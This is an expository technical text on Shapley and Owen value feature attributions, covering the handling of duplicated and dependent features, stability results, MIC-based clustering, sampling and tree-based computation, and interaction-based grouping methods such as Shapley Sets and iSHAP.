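Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of its features equals 1, and 0 otherwise. If we explain an input of all ones against a baseline of zeros, every nonempty set of features has value 1. With two features, the Shapley value gives each 1/2. Now suppose the data set also contains a copy of feature 1, and the model uses the copy in the same way. Each of the three columns then gets 1/3, so feature 1 and its copy together get 2/3 and feature 2 drops to 1/3, even though the copy adds no information.

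If feature 1 and its copy form a union, the quotient game still has two players with 1/2 each. The Owen value gives 1/4 to feature 1, 1/4 to the copy and 1/2 to feature 2, as before.

This protection extends to every feature outside the union, in any game, as the neutrality axiom requires. Suppose several columns replace a feature k in a union B, and all of them belong to B. Suppose also that a coalition with all the new columns is worth what it was worth with k, and that a coalition with none of them is worth what it was worth without k. For a feature i in another union, the Owen formula uses only coalitions made up of whole outside unions and some members of i's own union. Each of these coalitions contains either all the new columns or none of them, so its worth stays the same. The weights also stay the same, because they depend only on the number of unions and the size of i's union. So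 i's Owen value does not change and, by efficiency, neither does B's total.

The proof does not cover the other members of B. Suppose the game has three features in unions {1, 3} and {2}, so that the Owen value gives features 1, 2 and 3 credits of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding a copy of feature 1 to its union creates three interchangeable members with credits of 1/6 each, so feature 3 falls from 1/4 to 1/6. To keep feature 3 at 1/4, the analyst would have to put feature 1 and its copy in a smaller group inside the union.

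The assumption about worths is mild because the retrained model only has to match the old one on inputs where the two copies agree. It can do this whether it uses only the original column, only the copy or an average of the two. The columns have the same value when both are present, and also when both are absent, because the analyst then fills them in from the same row of data. The Shapley value can still change because it also uses coalitions with only one of the copies, and under the marginal value function those coalitions produce rows where the copies disagree.

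### Similar predictions with different credits

Features that are nearly copies cause a related problem. Two models can make almost the same predictions while relying on different columns, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models*, study what this does to the credits. (The paper had the title *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* until a 2024 revision.)

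In one of their examples, X1 and X2 each equal a hidden quantity Z plus a little independent noise, and X3 is independent of both. All three features average zero. Consider the models

f = (1 + α)X1 + (1 − α)X2 + X3

for α between 0 and 1. Let Z have variance 1 and the noise variance 0.005. The predictions for α = 0 and α = 1 then differ by only 0.1. (This and the other distances below are root mean squares over the data.) Under the marginal function, however, feature 1's credit doubles from X1 to 2X1 and feature 2's falls from X2 to 0. Under the conditional function, the credits of features 1 and 2 stay close to X1 and X2 whatever α is.

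The conditional function has a general guarantee of this kind. If the predictions of two models differ by d, and the Shapley values of feature i differ by dᵢ, then

d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ² ≤ d².

The proof is short and uses arrival orders. Credits are linear in the model, so we can treat the difference between the two models as a single model and explain that. In a given order, a feature's credit is the change in the expected difference when its value becomes known. These successive changes are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of the difference, which is at most d². Averaging over orders cannot increase this sum, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The same proof works for the Owen value, which averages over fewer orders.

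Marginal credits have no such limit. If the model is 10(X1 − X2) and the standard deviation of the noise is reduced to 0.01, the predictions are about 0.14 in size, while the two credits, 10X1 and −10X2, are each about 10. Reducing the noise further can make the ratio of credits to predictions arbitrarily large.

Two models can make identical predictions on the data and still give features different marginal Shapley values. Suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. One model always returns 0. Another returns 1 when X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, and 0 otherwise, so it also returns 0 on every row of the data. At the input (1, 1), the marginal Shapley values are 0 and 0 for the first model, and 1/4 and −1/4 for the second. The difference comes entirely from the models' outputs at (1, 0), an input that never occurs. The two features' values sum to 0 in both models.

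### Why group totals agree under both value functions

Miroshnikov and colleagues show that union totals are stable in general if the unions are statistically independent of one another. Every coalition in the quotient game consists of whole unions. If the unions are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the others, so the two value functions assign each coalition the same worth. Each union therefore earns the same credit in the quotient game under both functions and, by the quotient game property, has the same Owen total.

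The marginal totals thus have the same guarantee as the conditional function, so models with similar predictions have similar group totals, however they use the features inside each group. The theorem puts no condition on the form of the model. For sums of ordinary Shapley values, Miroshnikov and colleagues prove the same agreement only when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group.

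They show why that condition matters with the model f = X2X3 and unions {1, 2} and {3}. X1 and X2 may depend on each other but not on X3, and every feature averages zero. The marginal Shapley values of features 1 and 2 add up to ½X2X3, and feature 3 also gets ½X2X3. Under the conditional function the pair gets

½X2X3 − ⅙E[X2 | X1]X3,

where E[X2 | X1] is the expected value of X2 once X1 is known, and feature 3 gets the rest. The extra term comes from the coalition {1, 3}. It is worth 0 under the marginal function, but under the conditional function X1 gives information about X2.

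The effect is largest when X1 is an exact copy of X2. If each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the credits at (1, 1, 1) are as follows.

| Rule and value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, marginal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley, conditional | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owen, marginal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen, conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

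The Owen value gives the pair 1/2 under both functions. The copy lowers the pair's conditional Shapley total here, but in the opening example a copy raised it from 1/2 to 2/3. The three-way interaction is negative in this game and positive in the opening example. An analyst therefore cannot correct for copies by scaling down the credit of every duplicated feature. The table also shows that the split of credit inside the union still differs between the two functions.

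Groups in real data are rarely independent. For each set of unions, Miroshnikov and colleagues take the probability that a combination of values would have if these unions were independent of the rest, and divide it by the combination's actual probability. If this ratio is always close to 1, the group totals under the two functions are also close, and the bound on their difference shrinks in proportion to the ratio's largest deviation from 1. The bound does not limit the difference when independent groups would produce combinations that never occur in the data.

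### Clustering by the maximal information coefficient

To use the theorem, an analyst has to find groups with strong dependence inside them and little between them. Miroshnikov and colleagues measure the dependence between two features with the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which David Reshef and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works by laying a grid over the scatter plot of the two features. Each grid has a mutual information, which measures how much knowing a point's column reveals about its row. Dividing this by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The MIC is the largest value that any grid can reach:

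MIC(X, Y) = max over grids G of I(X, Y on G) / log(min(rows, columns)).

Suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time and agree in 90% of rows. Only a two-by-two grid is useful. Its mutual information is 0.53 bits and the divisor is 1 bit, so the MIC is 0.53. The MIC would be 1 if the features were exact copies and 0 if they were independent.

Unlike ordinary correlation, the MIC detects nonlinear relationships. If X is uniform between −1 and 1 and Y = X², their correlation is 0 but their MIC is 1. Replacing a feature with its logarithm, or any other strictly increasing function, leaves the MIC unchanged. The estimator that Miroshnikov and colleagues use takes time proportional to the number of rows.

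The distance between two features is 1 − MIC. A clustering algorithm starts with each feature in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The distance between two groups can be, for example, the average distance between their members. The merges form a tree in which strongly dependent features join near the bottom, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a partition. A lower cut gives more and smaller groups, which may still depend on one another.

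Because the MIC compares features two at a time, it can miss dependence that involves three. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, and let X3 equal 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these features determine the third, but every pair is independent, so every MIC is 0 and the algorithm has no basis for grouping them. If the model returns X3 and X3 = 1, the marginal credits of features 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1/2, and the conditional credits are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/3. The theorem does not apply to this partition because it requires the unions to be jointly independent, not just pairwise independent.

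### Models trained on simulated data

Miroshnikov and colleagues used data with a known structure to test the effect of grouping. They drew a hidden variable Z uniformly between −1 and 1. X1 is Z plus noise, X2 is √2 sin(πZ/4) plus noise, and X3 is independent of both. The outcome is 3X2X3 plus a little noise. X1 does not appear in this formula, but a model can use it as a substitute for X2.

They trained two models on the same 25,000 samples, one with XGBoost and the other with a standard gradient boosting machine (GBM). Both programs build decision trees in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They then computed marginal Shapley values for 1,000 of the samples, first for the three features and then for the unions {1, 2} and {3}. The table gives the typical size of each quantity, and its last column shows the difference between the models, calculated sample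 by sample.

| | XGBoost | GBM | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.379 | 1.378 | 0.090 |
| X1 | 0.026 | 0.192 | 0.181 |
| X2 | 0.667 | 0.514 | 0.187 |
| X3 | 0.683 | 0.685 | 0.051 |
| {X1, X2} as one player | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.052 |
| {X3} as one player | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.049 |

XGBoost barely uses X1, while the GBM gets from X1 some of the information it could get from X2. The credits of X1 and X2 therefore differ between the models by about twice as much as the predictions do. Grouping the two features reduces this difference to 0.052. The difference over all players together falls from 0.265 to 0.071, which is below the difference in predictions.

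The improvement comes mostly from adding the credits of X1 and X2, and little of it comes from how the Owen value forms totals. The outcome depends on a product of two features, so the models' main interactions should be between pairs of features. For such interactions, the summed Shapley values of a union's members equal the union's credit as one player in the quotient game. X3's credit supports this, differing between the models by 0.051 under the ordinary Shapley value and by 0.049 as a union. Credits add up to the same total either way (efficiency), so the summed credit of X1 and X2 must also behave much like their credit as one player.

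In another experiment, the team varied the noise in X1 and X2, trained an XGBoost model on each of five data sets, and compared the models with the true function 3X2X3 on a mixture of all five. The table gives each model's distance from the true function.

| Noise level in training | Predictions | Credit of X1 | All single-feature credits | All group credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.960 | 0.052 |
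| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.475 | 0.042 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.406 | 0.039 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.315 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.037 |

Without noise, X1 determines X2 exactly, and the model used X1 alone. Its credits for X1 and X2 are 0.674 and 0, compared with 0 and 0.682 for the true function. A scientist who read these credits as facts about the world would pick the wrong variable, although the model's predictions are off by only about 5%. The group credits are close to the true function's in every row. From them, the scientist could learn that X1 and X2 matter together, but not which of them drives the outcome.

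### Credit-card and superconductor data

Real features are seldom such close copies. The team used public records on 30,000 credit-card customers to predict who would default. After removing sex, marital status and age, they trained a model on the other 20 features with CatBoost, another gradient boosting program. Cutting the MIC tree at a height of 0.49 gave 12 groups. One contained the bill amounts for six months, and three others each contained the repayment records for two months.

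Dependence between features can distort a ranking. Each of the six monthly bills gets less credit than the customer's credit limit, but together they get more. Ranking the features singly would put the credit limit first, even though the billing history has the larger effect.

On these data, the Owen and Shapley values of single features are nearly the same. Miroshnikov and colleagues attribute this to fairly weak dependence and to the model's shallow trees, each of which uses at most five features. The model was probably close to a sum of single-feature effects and pair interactions, and for such a model the choice of groups makes little difference to any feature's credit.

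They then trained 20 more models with predictions close to those of the first, and measured how much the Owen credits changed. They did the same with 25 models that use 81 features of a material's chemical formula to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. The largest difference in predictions was 0.267 for the credit-card models and 2.81 for the superconductor models. The next table gives the largest differences in credits.

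| Data | Height of cut | Single-feature Owen credits | Group totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.49 (12 groups) | 0.388 | 0.364 |
| | 0.62 (10 groups) | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| | 0.65 (9 groups) | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| | 0.77 (5 groups) | 0.386 | 0.269 |
| Superconductors | 0.30 | 11.29 | 7.21 |
| | 0.40 | 11.27 | 6.48 |
| | 0.50 | 11.12 | 5.02 |
| | 0.55 | 11.15 | 4.97 |
| | 0.60 | 11.15 | 4.05 |
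| | 0.66 | 11.17 | 2.45 |

The benefit is larger for the superconductors, whose features depend on one another more strongly. In both data sets, the group totals become about as stable as the predictions only at the highest cut. Part of this stability is automatic, because a single group of all the features would get credit equal to the prediction minus the average, which cannot vary more than the prediction does. Such a group would explain nothing, and although five groups for 20 credit-card features may still be useful, they lose a good deal of detail. A higher cut also does not always improve stability, since going from 12 groups to 10 made the credit-card totals less stable.

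### Credits inside a union can remain unstable

The single-feature column hardly changes from one cut to the next. The paper's abstract describes a stabilising effect "on both group and individual levels", but these experiments show it only for groups. The theorems cover a single feature in two cases, both requiring independent unions. In one, the feature is alone in its union, so its credit is the union's total. In the other, the members of its union are independent of one another, so dependence would give no reason to group them.

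The linear model from earlier shows why the other cases fail. Because it is linear, its marginal Owen values equal its Shapley values even when X1 and X2 form a union, so at α = 1 they are still 2X1 and 0. Splitting the union's credit still requires running the model on mismatched values of X1 and X2.

The proof from arrival orders shows that an Owen value computed with the conditional function avoids this. Conditional worths are hard to estimate for many features, because the analyst needs the distribution of the absent features given every possible set of present ones. The task is much easier when the unions are independent, because the Owen value never splits more than one union at a time, so the analyst only has to model how the members of each union depend on one another. For a union of two features, that means predicting each one from the other. If this is impractical, reporting only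 the group total is safer than reporting a marginal split that may reverse in the next training run.

Whether the instability is a fault depends on what the credits are for. The XGBoost model and the GBM use X1 differently, which someone auditing either model would want to know and a stable total would hide. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider a different use, in which a customer applies for credit twice and the lender replaces its model in between. Group totals would give this customer consistent reasons if the two models make similar predictions. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, describe a group's credit as an "explanation of information". The description fits because the total measures the effect of the information the columns jointly record, regardless of which column the model uses.

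### Estimating Owen values by sampling

Even with groups, computing exact Owen values can take very many model runs. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, reduce the computation by drawing a coalition and a row of background data at the same time. To estimate feature i's credit, the algorithm repeats these steps K times.

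1. Draw a set of outside unions and a set of other members of i's union, with the probabilities given by the weights in Owen's formula.
2. Draw one row of background data to fill in the absent features.
3. Run the model once with i present and once with i absent, and record the difference.

The estimate is the average of the K differences. Its typical error is proportional to 1/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. A nested method, which draws K coalitions and averages each over K background rows, would need on the order of K² model runs for an error of the same order. With K = 1,000, joint sampling takes 2,000 runs per feature, while the nested method takes about two million.

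The model 3X1 + 2X3 + 6X1X2X3 from earlier sections, with unions {1, 2} and {3} and a baseline of zeros, shows how precise such an estimate is. Feature 2 adds 6 to one of the four equally likely coalitions it can join and 0 to the other three. A single draw therefore has a mean of 1.5, the correct Owen value, and a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error is about 0.08 after 1,000 draws and 0.03 after 10,000.

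Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already used joint sampling for the Shapley value but did not prove how fast it converges. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove error bounds and extend the method to the Owen value, Kamijo's two-step value and other rules. The method works for any model because it only needs the model's outputs.

### Exact values for ensembles of trees

Sampling may be unnecessary for ensembles of decision trees. Filom and colleagues (2024), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, use the fact that each tree usually contains only a few of the features. Features that a tree does not use are null players in that tree's marginal game, so one can compute each tree's Owen values without them and then add up the results across trees.

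CatBoost trees are especially convenient because all splits at the same depth test the same feature against the same threshold, so a tree of depth 8 can use at most eight features. In a CatBoost model of the superconductor data, the average tree used 7.5 of the 81 features, compared with about 25 in an XGBoost model and 23 in a LightGBM model.

The algorithm computes the credits for every leaf of every CatBoost tree in advance and stores them in tables. To explain a new prediction, it finds the leaf that the input reaches in each tree and adds up the stored credits. It needs no background data, because the trained model records how much of the training data reached each leaf. The team timed it on four data sets, grouping the features by hierarchical clustering based on their dependence. The times are in seconds, and the tables were built without parallel processing.

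| Data | Features | Groups | Building Shapley tables | Building Owen tables | 100 Owen explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 81 | 11 | 20.1 | 32.0 | 0.034 |
| Aircraft control | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.006 |
| Online news | 58 | 37 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 0.015 |
| Particle physics | 28 | 27 | 51.1 | 252.0 | 0.068 |

The Owen tables took longer to build than the Shapley tables, although the Owen value needs fewer coalitions. Each tree uses so few features that the Owen value avoids few coalitions, and the team used a different program for each value. Once the tables exist, an explanation takes less than a millisecond. In the particle physics data, the clustering joined only two of the 28 features, so the Owen value could hardly differ from the Shapley value.

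Filom and colleagues also warn about path-dependent TreeSHAP, a popular shortcut for tree models that fills in absent features by following the tree's own branches. They construct two trees that compute the same function but split on their two features differently. For some inputs, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features in opposite orders for the two trees, while the marginal Shapley values are the same for both. Grouping features by dependence does not address this problem, because it comes from how the algorithm calculates v.

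## Groups found from interactions in the model

Clustering features by dependence uses only the data, so it gives the same groups for every model trained on those data. Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, instead uses the game that explains the model to look for non-separable groups. These are the smallest sets of features whose joint effect cannot be written as a sum of separate effects. The method gives each group a single credit.

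Their main example is the model f = X1 + 2X2X3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. This gives the same three-player game used earlier to introduce the Shapley value, where player 1 earns 1 alone and players 2 and 3 earn 2 only as a pair. The Shapley value again gives each feature 1, while Shapley Sets gives 1 to X1 and 2 to the pair {X2, X3}.

Sivill and Flach consider the equal credits misleading because changing X2 or X3 moves the output twice as much as changing X1. The example comes from *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021), which compares this model with X1 + X2 + X3. Both models return 3 at (1, 1, 1), and every feature has a Shapley value of 1 in both, but setting X2 to 0 lowers the output by 2 in the first model and by 1 in the second. In the first model, the pair's credit of 2 matches the effect of removing either X2 alone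 or both features.

### The interaction test and the search

Shapley Sets treats two sets of features A and B as interacting when

|v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B)| > ε,

where ε is a small threshold. The expression between the bars is the sum of all interactions within A ∪ B that involve members of both sets.

Testing every pair of features would be slow, so Sivill and Flach adapt an existing search method. *A Recursive Decomposition Method for Large Scale Continuous Optimization* (Sun, Kirley and Halgamuge, 2017) introduced the method to split large optimisation problems into smaller ones.

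1. Start a group with one feature and test it against all the remaining features at once.
2. If they do not interact, the group is complete.
3. If they do, split the remaining features in half and test the group against each half. Keep halving until only single features are left, and add the interacting ones to the group.
4. Test the enlarged group against the features still outside it, and repeat until the group stops growing. Then start a new group.

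In the example, the test of X1 against {X2, X3} gives 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, so X1 forms a group by itself. The test of X2 against X3 gives 2 − 0 − 0 = 2, so they form a group. Each group's credit is its worth, v({1}) = 1 and v({2, 3}) = 2.

The fourth step also groups features that interact only through other features. Sun and colleagues give the example x1² + (x2 − x3)² + (x3 − x4)². No term contains both x2 and x4, but both interact with x3, so all three end up in one group.

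Sun and colleagues prove that the search needs fewer than 6n log₂ n function evaluations for n variables. For 1,000 variables, this bound is about 60,000, compared with about 500,000 for a complete table of pairwise interactions. In an explanation, each evaluation computes the worth of a coalition, which may take many runs of the model.

Testing many features at once can miss interactions that cancel each other out. In the model X1X2 − X1X3, explained at (1, 1, 1) against a baseline of zeros, the test of X1 against the other two features gives 0, and the search leaves all three ungrouped. Sivill and Flach reduce this risk by testing on randomly drawn rows of data, where exact cancellation is unlikely if the features are continuous. Random rows work less well for yes-or-no features. If both the input and the baseline are random rows, and X2 and X3 are independent fair coin tosses, a test of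 the product X2X3 detects the interaction only when both features differ between the rows, which happens a quarter of the time, so a single test is not enough.

The threshold matters even more. The original optimisation method sets the threshold, ε, to a fixed proportion of the smallest absolute output among some random inputs. *A Fast Differential Grouping Algorithm for Large Scale Black-Box Optimization* (2019) notes that the user still has to choose this proportion, and that a single threshold works poorly when some parts of a function are much larger than others. In a trained model, many features may interact slightly, so the threshold also determines which interactions the explanation ignores.

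Adding the term 0.1X1X2 to the example model raises its output to 3.1. If ε is below 0.1, a test at this input joins all three features, and their group is credited with 3.1. If ε is slightly above 0.1, the groups are {1} and {2, 3} with credits of 1 and 2, which leaves 0.1 of the output unassigned. Shapley Sets satisfies efficiency only when no interaction involves features from different groups. Treating the same groups as composite players would split the extra term between them, for credits of 1.05 and 2.05.

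### Why these groups leave the Owen value unchanged

Sivill and Flach write that their method, Shapley Sets, is not equivalent to the Owen value because the Owen value requires an existing coalition structure, while Shapley Sets finds one. The Owen value also divides each union's total among its members, which Shapley Sets does not. The credits from the two methods are still closely related.

If the unions are the non-separable groups of v, and the search has found them exactly, then every interaction lies inside one union. This means u = 1 in the interaction rule c / (u × k), so the members of an interaction share it equally, as they do under the Shapley value. Every feature's Owen value therefore equals its Shapley value.

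The union's total follows in the same way. The members of a union B receive all the interactions and single-feature worths inside B, which add up to v(B), the worth of B alone. So B's total is the same whether we use Shapley Sets, treat B as a composite player, or add up its members' Owen values or Shapley values. In the example, the Owen value with unions {1} and {2, 3} is (1, 1, 1), and adding the credits within each union gives 1 and 2, the same as Shapley Sets.

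Groups found in this way therefore cannot replace an imposed coalition structure. An imposed structure changes the credits only where it splits an interaction of three or more features unevenly, and exact non-separable groups split no interactions. In the model 3X1 + 2X3 + 6X1X2X3, a search at (1, 1, 1) would put all three features in one group, and the Owen value would equal the Shapley value, (5, 2, 4). If features 1 and 2 come from one sensor, the unions {1, 2} and {3} change the Owen value to (4.5, 1.5, 5). The model's formula does not show that the two features share a sensor, so no search for interactions could discover it.

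The groups are still useful for reporting. Jullum and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about whether a group's total should be its credit as one player or the sum of its members' Shapley values, but the two totals are equal for exact non-separable groups. They also stay the same when an analyst merges some of the other groups.

An analyst who already has groups can check how close they come to this ideal. For two groups of features, *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) fits the best approximation to the model that allows interactions only within each group. The difference between the model and this approximation is the pure interaction between the groups. If it is small under the marginal value function, the choice of rule for dividing credit should make little difference to the group totals.

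### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues developed a measure of interaction that does not require groups in advance. They treat the coalitions as corners of a cube, where each edge represents one player joining a coalition and is labeled with that player's marginal contribution. For a player i, they keep the contributions on the edges where i joins and set all others to zero. They then use least squares to find the game whose marginal contributions are closest to these numbers. The worth of all players together in that game is i's Shapley value, and the errors left on the edges form i's residual.

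If a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, as X1 does in the model X1 + 2X2X3, its residual is zero. X2 adds 0 when X3 is absent and 2 when it is present, so its residual is 1/2 or −1/2 on every edge where X2 or X3 joins. X3's residual has the opposite sign on each of these edges. The residual of a set is the sum of its members' residuals, so the residual of {X2, X3} is zero. In general, a set has a zero residual when none of its members interacts with a feature outside the set. The non-separable groups are therefore the smallest sets with zero residuals.

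A non-zero residual can also reveal an effect that a group's credit does not show. In a hypothetical admissions model from Kumar and colleagues, the score is g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for department 1 and −1 for the other department. Applicants need a score above 0. At department 1, men score 2 and are admitted, while women score 0 and are rejected. For a woman applying there, gender and department each have a Shapley value of 0, because each raises the score by 1 if added first and lowers it by 1 if added second. Shapley Sets would join the two features and give the pair a credit of 0. Neither method shows that gender decided the outcome, but both features have non-zero residuals.

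The same thing can happen in a trained model. Kumar and colleagues explain a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. In one case, learning the light level raises the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40 when the hour is unknown, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.01 when the hour is known. These changes average only −0.04, even though both are large.

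Computing exact residuals requires the worth of every coalition, which limits them to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues propose the residuals as a warning to attach to a Shapley value, not as credits. They leave open whether such warnings would help people make better decisions.

### Experiments with Shapley Sets

Sivill and Flach first tested their method on three formulas with known groups. One of them was

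2X0X2X3 + 4X4X5 − 3X1² − X6,

whose groups are {0, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {1} and {6}. They drew seven independent features and explained 100 samples with the marginal value function. Shapley Sets had an average error of 0 on all three formulas, while the Shapley value had errors of 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540.

These errors depend on how the experiment defines a feature's true value, which is the value of its whole group. For 2X1X2 at (1, 1), each feature has a true value of 2, although the total output is also 2. The Shapley value gives each feature 1, and both count as errors. Any rule that divides a group's value among its features would usually fail this test. Adding up the Shapley values within each group would also have given an error of 0, because on exact non-separable groups the sum equals the group's value. The experiment shows that the search can find the groups in simple formulas, but not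 that Shapley values are inaccurate.

The second experiment used data with dependent features. The outcome was a weighted sum of five features, one of which was a fixed multiple of another. Sivill and Flach trained a linear regression and an XGBoost model on 2,000 samples, then trained another XGBoost model after adding an exact copy of one feature. They took each feature's true attribution to be its weight times its value. Shapley Sets used the conditional value function.

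| Model explained | Shapley Sets | Shapley, marginal | Shapley, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.204 | 0.226 | 0.211 |
| XGBoost | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| XGBoost with a copied feature | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.150 |

The differences in the first two rows are small compared with the variation between samples. The paper's text states that the marginal function had a lower error than the conditional one for the linear regression, but the printed numbers show the reverse. In the last row, the copy doubled the error of the conditional Shapley value, because credit shifted to it from other features. Shapley Sets put the copy in the same group as the original and had almost the same error as before. Sivill and Flach do not explain how they compared a group's credit with the true values of single features, so the size of the advantage is hard to interpret.

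The last experiment used three data sets from the SHAP library, a collection of explanation tools. It compared Shapley Sets with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and with Tree SHAP. Sivill and Flach used two scores, and lower is better for both. For the deletion score, they removed the feature or group with the largest credit and measured how far the new prediction was from the baseline. For the score they call sensitivity, they measured the gap between the sum of the credits and the amount to be explained.

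| Score and data | Shapley Sets, marginal | Shapley Sets, conditional | Kernel SHAP | Tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Boston | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| Deletion, Diabetes | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| Deletion, Correlation | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Sensitivity, Boston | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Sensitivity, Diabetes | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
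| Sensitivity, Correlation | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.035 |

Sivill and Flach write that Shapley Sets has the lowest deletion score on every data set, but the printed score for Tree SHAP on the Diabetes data, 0.010, is lower. That score may be a misprint for a number near 0.10, since its standard deviation of 0.082 is close to Kernel SHAP's 0.085.

A larger problem is that Shapley Sets can remove several features at once, while the other two methods remove one at a time. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that this may affect the deletion score, but argue that removing more features does not guarantee a lower score. They show two predictions for which Kernel SHAP's order of removal works worse. However, they do not report group sizes, and a single group of all the features would score a perfect 0 on both measures without explaining anything. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of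 features under each method.

### When every feature joins one group

For the model X1X2X3, Shapley Sets gives a single credit to all three features together. Sivill and Flach concede that this is not useful as an explanation, although it shows that the model has no separate parts. They suggest that future versions could also look for factors that multiply. The Owen value can still divide the credit among the features if someone supplies the unions.

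Interactions between pairs of features can produce a large group. In the model X1X2 + X2X3 + … + X9X10, each product shares a feature with the next, so all ten features form one group. Under the marginal function, this model's Owen and Shapley values are equal for every grouping, because no interaction involves more than two features. The group's size therefore does not indicate how much a coalition structure could change the credits.

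The groups also depend on the output scale. If the analyst uses the marginal function to explain a logistic regression's log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the features, every feature is its own group. If the analyst explains the probability instead, the features generally all interact and form one group. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) argues more broadly that accurate models are often hard to explain afterwards because nothing forces them to split into small additive parts.

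The conditional value function is more likely to produce one large group because it also joins features that depend on each other in the data. For example, in the model X1 + 2X2X3, if X1 is a multiple of X2, the marginal function gives the groups {1} and {2, 3}, but the conditional function puts all three features together. Sivill and Flach suggest comparing the two results to see whether features interact in the model or only in the data.

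Even weak dependence can connect features. Consider the linear model X1 + 3X2, explained at (1, 1), where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation is ρ, X1 alone is worth 1 + 3ρ, X2 alone is worth 3 + ρ, and the pair is worth 4. The interaction is therefore −4ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 produces an interaction of −0.4. The threshold determines how much correlation is enough to join two features. Sivill and Flach found that their conditional groups varied widely under the usual threshold rule, and they recommend looking for a method that depends less on the threshold.

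### Related methods and ways to limit group size

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) introduced Archipelago in *How does this interaction affect me?*, three years before Shapley Sets. It does much the same as Shapley Sets, which Sivill and Flach believed was the first method to find groups automatically and give them credits. Archipelago tests each pair of features for interaction twice, once with all other features at a fixed baseline and once with all of them at their actual values. It then merges interacting pairs that share a feature, which produces groups that don't overlap, and credits each group with its worth alone, measured against the baseline. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features, but pairwise tests find the interactions in X1X2 − X1X3 that the halving search can miss.

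Tsang and colleagues also explain why a group's credit should not be its interaction alone. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the predicted rating of a film review by 2, and together lower it by 3. Their interaction is +1, because together they lower the rating by 1 less than the sum of their separate effects. A credit of +1 would make the two words look like praise, while their joint worth of −3 correctly shows that they lower the rating.

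Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, address the problem of large groups directly. Their method, iSHAP, uses a statistical test to find pairs that interact on average over random coalitions. It then chooses the partition with the smallest value of

(v(N) − Σ v(B))² + λ Σ |B|(|B| − 1)/2,

where both sums run over the groups B. The first part measures how much of the prediction the separate groups fail to account for. The second charges λ for every pair of features that share a group, so a large set of connected features can still end up in several groups.

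For the model X1 + 2X2X3 + 0.1X1X2 at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to zero, the partition {1}, {2, 3} scores 0.01 + λ. Keeping all three features together scores 3λ, and separating them all scores 4.41. The formula selects the partition with the lowest score, which is {1}, {2, 3} for any λ between 0.005 and 4.4. The method then treats each group as a single player, and the groups' credits of 1.05 and 2.05 add up to the model's output of 3.1.

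The formula checks only the total, so it can miss interactions that cancel each other. For X1X2 − X3X4 at (1, 1, 1, 1), the two interactions cancel, and leaving all four features separate incurs no penalty. The best partition would then contain no groups, although the model consists entirely of interactions.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the credits could predict the model's output on new inputs that mix the features of two data points. On a credit data set, iSHAP explained about 90% of the variation in the output, against 60–70% for the other methods. This test gives better evidence for grouping than the deletion scores, because a single group of all the features would not help predict the output for a mixture.

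Xu and colleagues also explain a random forest's prediction that a 55-year-old COVID-19 patient would survive. Single-feature Shapley values give the patient's high blood pressure a credit of +7 percentage points, although it is a known risk factor. iSHAP groups age, high blood pressure and diabetes together. They attribute the positive effect to the patient's age, since the two conditions lower predicted survival less at 55 than among the older patients who make up much of the data. The group makes this interpretation easier to see, but a person still has to work out what the interaction means. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) similarly criticizes measures of interaction because they do not show whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off.

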